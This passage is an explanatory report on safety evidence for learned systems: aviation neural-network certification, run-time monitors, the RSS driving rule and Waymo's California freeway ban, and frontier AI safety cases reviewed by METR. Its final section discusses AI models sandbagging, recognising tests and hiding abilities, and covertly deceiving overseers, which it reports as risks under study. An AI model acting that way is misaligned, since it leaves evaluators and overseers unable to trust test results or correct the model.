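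A developer can account for rounding on the aircraft's computer by proving the property with a margin. If the proof shows that the output stays at least 0.01 inside its limit, and a separate analysis shows that rounding changes the output by at most 0.001, the property also holds on that computer. The developer must also account for rounding in the proof tool itself.

Rounding is one of several changes between training and flight. Developers often train a network on powerful machines and then convert it to run on a small aircraft computer. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, call it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after this conversion.

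### The bearing-life estimator

EASA worked with Collins Aerospace on the ForMuLA project (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) to find out what proofs could contribute to certification. Their April 2023 report covers a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last from a series of recent sensor measurements. Ground staff use the estimates to plan maintenance.

Collins also contributed three versions of the estimator to the competition, with these kinds of properties:

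| Property | What the tool tries to prove |
|---|---|
| Stability | The estimate changes little when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40% |
| Monotonicity | The estimate moves in the expected direction when measurements shift steadily by 5% to 20% |
| If-then | When the inputs are within certain ranges, the estimate is within an expected range |

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, checked properties such as stability around the points in a test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for counterexamples. Ideally, stability would hold around every possible input, but they left for later work how closely their local results approximate that global property.

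Statistics can partly fill this gap. Suppose developers draw 4,603 points at random from realistic data and prove stability around every one of them. They can then claim with 99% confidence, using the formula for failure-free tests, that stability fails around fewer than one in 1,000 points from the same source. Each proof covers every small change to its point, which no number of tests could do. But the overall claim is still statistical, and it depends on the data matching real use.

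EASA's summary of the report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, gives statistical methods a supporting role, such as checking data quality. It concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some key certification objectives. It also says the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. The report does not recommend a particular method or tool. Success with one maintenance aid does not show what EASA would accept for flight controls.

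### What EASA asks for

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements. Its concept papers set objectives for this. The last column of the table suggests where a proof could help:

| What the developer must show | Typical evidence | Possible use of a proof |
|---|---|---|
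| The data suit the intended conditions | Checks of completeness, accuracy and labelling | Little, because this is mainly a statistical question |
| The network performs well on new data | Results on independent data and a numerical limit on expected error | Limits on the output between test points |
| Small disturbances do not upset it | Tests with noisy, altered and unusual inputs | Stability for every input in a region |
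| The version on the aircraft behaves like the trained one | Comparison of the two versions | The same limits, if the proof allows for rounding |

Formal methods are optional under this guidance and could satisfy only part of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring them as an acceptable means of compliance, along with monitors that run during flight. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) interpret the first concept paper as advocating formal methods. But *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) says the second concept paper names advanced methods without giving detailed instructions for meeting the objectives. A developer with a proof would therefore still have to agree with EASA on what the proof counts as evidence for.

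EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under their supervision. EASA's plan for the rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases them on the second concept paper. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt the rules for each area of aviation.

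In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems with greater autonomy. In a conference paper that September, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects, including clear requirements, verification, robustness testing, controls on data and monitoring in service. The summary does not mention formal proof, and it does not list the second proposal among EASA's recent publications.

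According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service, and none at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. An international committee that includes regulators has been drafting a common standard, ED-324/ARP6983, but the first version covers only levels C and D because the members could not agree on guidance for the higher ones. For now, even an excellent proof would not get a network approved for the most critical functions by this route.

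### The FAA's case-by-case approach

EASA began with general objectives, whereas the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. An applicant proposes a use to the FAA, and the two record in an issue paper how it can comply.

Collins went through this process with a small network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude. It chose this function partly because a failure would have only minor effects, since the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its training process, and supplied test results. The FAA agreed to a means of compliance, but it did not treat the network's being only one part of a larger system as a reason to relax its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not mention a formal proof in their account of the case.

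The FAA has also told industry that it wants evidence about a finished network's characteristics, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, and its sensitivity to changes in the input. A stability proof gives direct evidence about sensitivity. The FAA worries that the draft international standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network they deploy.

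The FAA also supports a framework called the Overarching Properties, which lets applicants propose their own methods. Applicants must show that the defined behaviour is what people want, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra does no unacceptable harm. Luettig and colleagues tried both this framework and EASA's objectives on a network that identifies which lamp is plugged into an aircraft's electronics. They met key EASA objectives, but many others did not apply because those objectives concern interaction with people. The Overarching Properties helped them find several objections to their own safety argument.

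Neither approach yet specifies how much evidence is enough. NASA researchers wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) to inform the FAA's guidance. It lists formal methods among the relevant evidence but leaves open what would be sufficient for functions of different criticality.

Cofer, who works for Collins, has suggested that developers test networks used for the least critical functions much like any other software. Under this proposal, more critical functions, up to level A, could use small networks with a few well-defined inputs if developers showed by proof, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing that there was no unintended behaviour. In 2023 Cofer did not think complex networks, such as those that interpret camera images, could meet this standard.

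### Run-time assurance

Developers can limit what a network is able to do instead of proving anything about the network itself. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks the system and switches control to a backup if the network is about to cause danger. Developers then try to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup keep the system safe whatever the network does.

Suppose a network flies a drone that must not cross a boundary. The drone is moving towards it at 20 metres per second, and the backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The monitor works like this:

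```
every half second:
    estimate the drone's position and speed
    if the backup could still stop in time after one more second,
       whatever the network does in that second:
           leave the network in control
    otherwise:
           switch to the backup
```

It seems the monitor should act when the drone is 75 metres from the boundary. At 20 metres per second, and slowing by 4 metres per second every second, the drone needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to brake. It travels another 20 metres during the one-second delay before braking, which covers the half second until the next check and the half second needed to switch. The remaining 5 metres allow for error in the position estimate.

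But the network might speed up the drone during the delay. If the drone accelerates at 4 metres per second squared, it travels 22 metres and reaches 24 metres per second, and braking then takes 72 metres. With the 5 metres for sensor error, the monitor needs 99 metres. If the developers had set the limit at 75 metres, the drone could overshoot the boundary by 24 metres.

The safety argument has two conditions. The drone must start in a recoverable state, one from which the backup can keep it safe. The monitor must then leave the network in control only if the drone will still be in a recoverable state when a switch to the backup could take effect. If both conditions hold, the drone never leaves the recoverable states. The proof doesn't require knowing how the network makes its decisions, but it does rely on assumptions about the brakes, the wind, the delay and the sensors.

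Sensing is often the weakest of these. If the monitor and the network use the same faulty position signal, both may classify an unsafe drone as safe. The problem is worse when the network interprets images. A monitor can easily compare a position with a boundary, but it has no simple way to check whether the network has failed to detect another aircraft. Developers can add a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. The lamp-identifying system does this with a second network that reconstructs each measurement and treats a large error as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. This provides useful statistical evidence, but it does not prove that the input is safe.

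Some situations may also have no safe backup. A drone that can hover may be able to stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup needs a safe turn or climb. In the ACAS X example with a slow pilot, no available advisory could prevent the near collision. A monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches such a state. A very cautious monitor will interrupt the network often, so the backup's own failures will matter more.

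Collins has demonstrated the approach for collision avoidance. Its system predicted the aircraft's path under the network's plan and under the backup's, compared both paths with the intruder's predicted path, and selected a plan. The scenarios included moving bad weather and a deliberately defective network. Cofer's slides show how the system worked but do not include how often it failed.

The industry standard ASTM F3269-17 sets out principles for designs that use run-time monitors, but EASA was still exploring such monitors as a means of compliance when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote. EASA also does not lower a network's assurance level just because the network is part of a larger system. A developer who adds a proved monitor must therefore still persuade the regulator that the monitor justifies asking for less evidence about the network.

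## Automated driving: a proved driving rule and millions of miles

In 2017 three researchers at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a rule for cars similar to the one for a drone's safety monitor, which has to act while there is still room to brake. They proved that a car obeying their rule will not cause certain kinds of collision. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, instead cites its crash record over more than 270 million miles. Regulators have mostly asked for a safety case, which could include both kinds of evidence.

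### The safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses ordinary ideas of careful driving mathematically. For example, a car must not run into the one ahead or cut in recklessly, and it must prevent any accident it can prevent without causing another.

The rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes hard, and the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is the follower's stopping distance minus the front car's:

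```
distance = v*r + a*r^2/2 + (v + a*r)^2 / (2*b) - u^2 / (2*B)

v, u   speeds of the following car and the front car
r      response time of the following car
a      its greatest acceleration during that time
b      the weakest braking it will then apply
B      the strongest braking expected of the front car
```

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The follower takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 5. It needs 111 metres to stop. A front car that brakes at 8 needs 56 metres, so the safe distance is 55 metres.

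The answer depends heavily on how hard the front car might brake:

| Strongest braking expected of the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 8 metres per second squared | 55 metres |
| 10 metres per second squared | 66 metres |
| Unlimited (it stops instantly) | 111 metres |

If the follower keeps 55 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², harder than assumed, the follower hits it at about 38 km/h. A cautious developer could assume unlimited braking, but the car would then have to keep 111 metres from every other vehicle, which would hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the figures the rule assumes, such as maximum braking, because those figures determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

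### What the theorem covers

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The car must then respond in the way assumed in the safe-distance formula, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not start while the situation is dangerous.

The proof starts from the fact that no collision can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes dangerous, it is still just long enough for the required response, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision. The same argument applies to each later dangerous situation. When several other cars are nearby, each limits how fast the car may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all.

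A car that follows the rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed all the rules. They do not claim that an RSS car can avoid every accident among human drivers, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, where causing one means failing to respond as the rules require.

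This definition leaves out some crashes that a passenger would want the car to prevent. Suppose the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle that the follower could not see. At 30 metres per second, the follower needs 45 metres to stop even if it brakes at 10 metres per second squared, and drivers on busy motorways often keep less than that. RSS lets the follower assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance, so the follower is not responsible if it hits the stationary vehicle. The swerving car broke the rules but was not in the collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it is unclear who is to blame. An RSS car may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly step into its path.

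Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a gap in the formula during a joint project with Intel, which then owned Mobileye. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but they may collide before then. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 20 and can brake at only 4. With a half-second response and no acceleration, the formula requires a gap of 21.25 metres. But after three and a half seconds, when both cars have slowed to 6 metres per second, the follower has gained 23.5 metres on the front car, so it would already have crashed if it had started 22 metres behind, a distance the formula allows.

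The original proof is valid under its assumption that the follower brakes less sharply than the front car. But someone who overlooked that assumption and used the formula when the follower brakes more sharply would get an unsafe answer. Koopman and colleagues supplied an extra formula for these cases. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also criticizes RSS for stating its rules as equations of motion instead of in formal logic. People therefore cannot derive the rules' logical consequences automatically, and may overlook ambiguities.

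### Perception and the road surface

The theorem takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing the sensing software that supplies these values. They argue that planning is hard to test on recordings, because other drivers react to what the car does, but that sensing can be tested this way. Developers can replay recorded drives to the sensing software, compare its output with the known positions of the objects, and reuse the same recordings if they later change the software.

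They also want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object, which greatly reduces the data needed. Directly supporting the target of one death in a billion hours of driving would take billions of hours. But if each of two subsystems makes a dangerous mistake once in about 32,000 hours, and their mistakes are independent, both will make one in the same hour only once in a billion hours. By the formula for failure-free tests, supporting the figure for one subsystem with 99% confidence takes about 146,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise estimate that they need on the order of 100,000 hours of data.

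The saving disappears if the subsystems tend to fail together. Suppose that 1% of each subsystem's mistakes have a cause that also makes the other fail, such as heavy spray from a lorry. Both will then fail at once about every 3 million hours, 300 times more often than the target allows. Testing each subsystem separately would not reveal this. British nuclear inspectors were wary of similar claims about pairs of computer systems. The recordings also need correct labels, because the test results are checked against them, and the people who label them may overlook a partly hidden cyclist.

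Koopman and colleagues doubt that the proof and the perception evidence can be separated so neatly. Sensor readings always contain some error, and with any filter there is a small chance that a run of bad readings will defeat it. The formula also depends on things the car's sensors cannot measure directly, such as the other car's brakes and the grip of its own tyres. Overheated brakes, worn treads or a puddle can make a car stop more slowly than the formula assumes.

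Downhill slopes and ice can greatly increase a car's stopping distance. On a gentle downhill slope, the maximum braking deceleration is roughly 9.8 × (friction − slope) metres per second squared. A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on a dry, flat road with a friction coefficient of 0.7 can stop in about 7 metres. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1 and a 5% downhill slope, it needs about 100 metres. On a 10% slope, braking would not slow it at all. Developers who assume the worst surface everywhere will produce a car too cautious for people to want to use, but a proof that assumes a typical surface will not hold in slippery conditions, when it matters most.

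Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into many narrow sets, such as dry and flat or wet and steep, and proving the rule separately for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right set. Testers still need evidence about perception, but they can answer a more specific question, such as how often the car mistakes ice for a wet road.

### The case from mileage

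Mobileye's researchers developed RSS partly because they did not think mileage could show that a car was safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that human driving causes one death per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. They calculate that a company would need to drive 30 billion miles to support a target death rate a thousand times lower, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software. This is an underestimate, because the formula for failure-free tests gives about 138 billion miles for 99% confidence.

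They also reject simulation as a substitute for driving the miles. A simulator might predict accidents accurately for one version of the software, but a new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't react to it as people would, the simulator will fail to predict the resulting accidents.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to meet a more modest goal. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its automated cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

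Waymo has now driven about that far. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. RAND's calculation was about deaths, and required a record with none. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in the injury rate shows up after far fewer miles. For example, if comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have had 180. Chance would typically change that number by only about 13, so it could not explain the gap.

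The result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same trips. How strong depends on whether the human drivers are comparable, since crash rates vary with the road, the city and the time of day. Waymo also carried out the analysis itself. The record combines many versions of the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would restart the count of miles after every change, which seems too strict for a small correction, but a major new version needs evidence of its own.

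### The freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard". According to Fortune, Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

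The order applied to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It had already halted them once that year. Its cars kept running on city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

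The restriction is consistent with the 82% figure, because an average over all miles can hide a high risk in rare situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mile in 10,000 passes through a freeway construction zone, and that Waymo's cars are 100 times more likely to cause an injury there than elsewhere. Those miles would add about 1% to Waymo's total injuries, so a reduction of 82% would become 81.8%. A regulator looking only at the average could not see the problem, although it could be deadly for road workers. The department acted on the cars' behaviour before anyone was hurt, and limited its order to the roads where the incidents had happened.

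A proof of RSS would not have prevented these incidents either. A car can keep a safe distance from every vehicle around it and still drive into a lane that workers have closed. To stay out, it has to recognise the cones and signs and interpret them correctly, and the formula for following distance covers neither task.

### What regulators ask for

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a parallel text that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

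The European Union has had its own rules since 2022. The table compares them with the UN rules and with federal practice in the United States:

| | UN rules | EU rules | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Required, and central to the assessment | Manufacturers must document that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Voluntary |
| Audit | Regular internal and external audits of safety management | Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety management and safety concept | No audit before sale |
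| Track and road tests | Both, together with simulation | Tests against performance requirements, and checks on simulation tools | Manufacturers decide how to test automated driving |
| Monitoring | Manufacturers monitor vehicles in use and report to authorities | Manufacturers report data from vehicles in use | Companies must report certain crashes |
| Formal model | No specific credit | No specific credit | No specific credit |

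The UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Authorities can ask for more tests or demonstrations if they are not convinced. The law firm Sidley Austin notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft global regulation set no numerical performance requirements and did not require any particular technology.

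One of the draft's requirements was that the system's driving must not cause a collision, which is very close to what RSS is meant to prove. A manufacturer could use an RSS proof to support this claim in its safety case. Mobileye's researchers wanted regulators to set the values for braking and response time, but the UN rules do not, so the manufacturer would have to justify its own. It would also need separate evidence about perception. Unlike Airbus, which was able to drop unit tests, the manufacturer would still have to do all the required tests.

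The UN rules also expect an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance that would let manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, either by comparing the system with a model driver or by describing the required behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). RSS could serve as such a description.

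The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as one greater than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable service. Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria, but they must consider accident data and the performance of careful drivers, and state how uncertain their results are. The regulation requires cars to keep appropriate distances and to detect and respond to a list of things that includes road works and police officers. A company whose safety case covered that list would have had to address the situations that led to California's order. The EU still limits most types of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. It lifted that limit for automated valet parking in March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

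Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise self-driving vehicles and monitor how they perform. Its safety principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the details of what evidence is needed, including the roles of safety cases, audits and tests, to later regulations, and it gives formal models no special status.

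The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, which makes it hard to base one on a safety case. According to Sidley, the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance instead. The possible chapters include safety cases, testing methods and work zones, and the public can comment until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In practice, states such as California decide where driverless cars may operate, and can withdraw permission if they see a problem.

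A formal rule may be more useful for monitoring than for approval. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on measures that could warn of danger before crashes happen. The research used American driving records that included 1,402 crashes. When one crash was compared with one stretch of normal driving, following distance correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. A regulator could therefore ask how often a fleet breaks its own distance rule, without waiting for injuries.

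Newer designs may make such rules harder to apply. At the same meeting, Japan raised concerns about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Investigators may not be able to tell why such a model made a particular decision. Checking the RSS rule requires explicit figures for the position and speed of every nearby vehicle, so if the model does not produce them, the developer has to add a separate perception system.

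## Frontier AI: what developers submit and what rules require

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, write software, answer questions about biology and operate other programs. This range of tasks is too wide for anyone to specify completely, so developers support their safety claims almost entirely with tests and expert judgement. Some now set out this evidence in a safety case or a risk report, but no American or European law requires a regulator to approve it before the developer releases a model.

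### From proposals to published reports

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that AI developers justify each release with a safety case, a method that six British industries already used. They described four kinds of argument: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, the model is trustworthy, or a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. Marie Buhl and colleagues made a similar proposal that year, covering a wider range of harms. The UK AI Security Institute then published templates for developers to adapt, including one for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks.

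Developers have since published arguments about real models. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 16 tests of stealth and awareness of surroundings to argue that the company's models could not yet deceive their overseers well enough to cause serious harm. Anthropic began with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic published general risk reports in February and August 2026. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covered only Claude Mythos Preview.

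### An argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined the institute's cyber template. The template's main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Its two supporting claims are that the model would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

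Arthur Goemans and colleagues, who wrote the template, support such claims by listing attack scenarios, choosing test tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and running the model on those tasks. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument needs at least six claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the important ways the model could help an attacker | Analysis by security experts, records of real attacks | An attack nobody thought of |
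| A model that could help with the attacks would pass the test tasks | Expert comparison of the tasks with real attacks | A model that fails the tasks but helps in another way |
| The testers got the model's best performance | Tools, extra training, many attempts | Attackers with better tools or methods |
| The model was not failing on purpose | Training on correct solutions, study of its reasoning | A model that recognises tests and hides its ability |
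| The model failed the tasks | Test results | Too few attempts, or wrong grading |
| The results still apply after release | Monitoring and repeated tests | A new version, new tools or further training |

The second claim is easy to overlook. Suppose an attack depends on finding an unknown flaw in a router, so the testers ask the model to find flaws in similar software. The model might fail at this and still save a skilled attacker weeks of work by explaining how the router's code fits together. Testers could test for this help by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

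The number of attempts also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers give a model 20 tasks and 10 attempts at each, and it fails all 200 times. If its real chance of success is 0.1% per attempt, this will happen about 82% of the time. But an attacker who can make 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success, and one may be enough, because it is usually obvious whether a break-in has worked. By the formula for failure-free tests, the testers can conclude with 99% confidence only that the model succeeds less than 2.3% of the time.

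#### Weak elicitation

Testers use the word "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model. If an attacker's software tools would raise the chance of success on each attempt from 0.1% to 2%, testers who used the same tools would see at least one success in 200 attempts about 98% of the time. Testers without them would probably see none, and would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability. Testers can never be sure that attackers won't find a better method later, so they need a margin between the model's best result and the level that would be dangerous.

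#### A model that underperforms on purpose

Giving a model more attempts does not help if it is failing deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Every result looks reassuring however long the tests go on, as with the faulty test oracle in Littlewood and Wright's calculation. Models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) says the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they behave differently as a result.

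One countermeasure is to train the model on correct solutions and then test it again. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to bring the ability back. This is encouraging, but those models hid the ability out of trained habit. A model that understood the purpose of the extra training might resist it, and testers may not have correct solutions for the tasks that worry them most.

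#### Changes after testing

Unlike a reactor's protection software, an AI model can become more capable without any change to the model itself, for example when someone connects it to a new tool or gives it more computing time per answer. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can also train it further.

The inability argument fails once models become capable enough. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought it might suffice for the models of the time. Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, less than a year and a half after the template. It could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A developer could hardly argue that such a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

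Even where the argument still applies, high confidence is hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues calculated that an assessor of a seven-part fragment would need about 99.3% confidence in each part to have 95% confidence in the conclusion.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The misalignment section sets out eight claims. The first, an inability claim, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the abilities they would need to do harm unnoticed.

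The third claim is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere but that nobody has found. Four lines of evidence support it:

| Line of evidence | How likely Anthropic thinks such misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
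| Study of how the company trained these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' behaviour | Unlikely |
| All four together | **Very unlikely** |

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four results supports alone. That is reasonable if the results rely on different assumptions, which is why British nuclear inspectors ask for several lines of argument. But a model that recognises tests could mislead the people who test its behaviour, and earlier models could have misled them in the same way, so two of the four results might fail together. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also says that covert capabilities may be stronger than it thinks and may change suddenly as models grow.

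The report includes Claude's review of the assessment. The review may catch mistakes, but it cannot count as independent evidence, because the report is partly about whether Claude models can be trusted.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also revealed a more capable model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release but that its staff were already using heavily. A safety case that covered only public release would have left out Model 2.

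### METR's assessments

Anthropic wrote the report about its own models, and METR has reviewed parts of this and earlier reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate to establish it. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

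METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A nuclear inspector in the same position could have told the operator to submit a better case, but METR could only publish its opinion. Anthropic did plan to correct the report.

The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

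#### A disputed threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress in AI research, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. The public version of the August report said that AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold.

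METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in question posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR also made its own assessment of the acceleration. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic let the team use its models for free. The team studied records and test scores but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

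Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

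On 10 November, five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be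 ideal".

The company's reason is plausible, since rivals could use a detailed account of what speeds up AI research. But because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check the explanation for the acceleration, which is the part most open to interpretation. Regulators often see confidential evidence that the public cannot. Nuclear inspectors can also demand more evidence and act on what they find, whereas Anthropic could decline METR's requests.

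In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced new terms that give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a general rule for research papers that make claims about AI safety. If researchers can publish their evidence, the claim receives full weight. If only confidential reviewers can see it, the claim receives strong but qualified support. If no outsider can see it, researchers may mention the claim but may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. The METR assessment would probably belong in the middle group.

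### What the rules require

DO-178C tells the developers of aircraft software what evidence to produce. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much is enough. The rules that do exist differ in whether anyone can overrule that decision:

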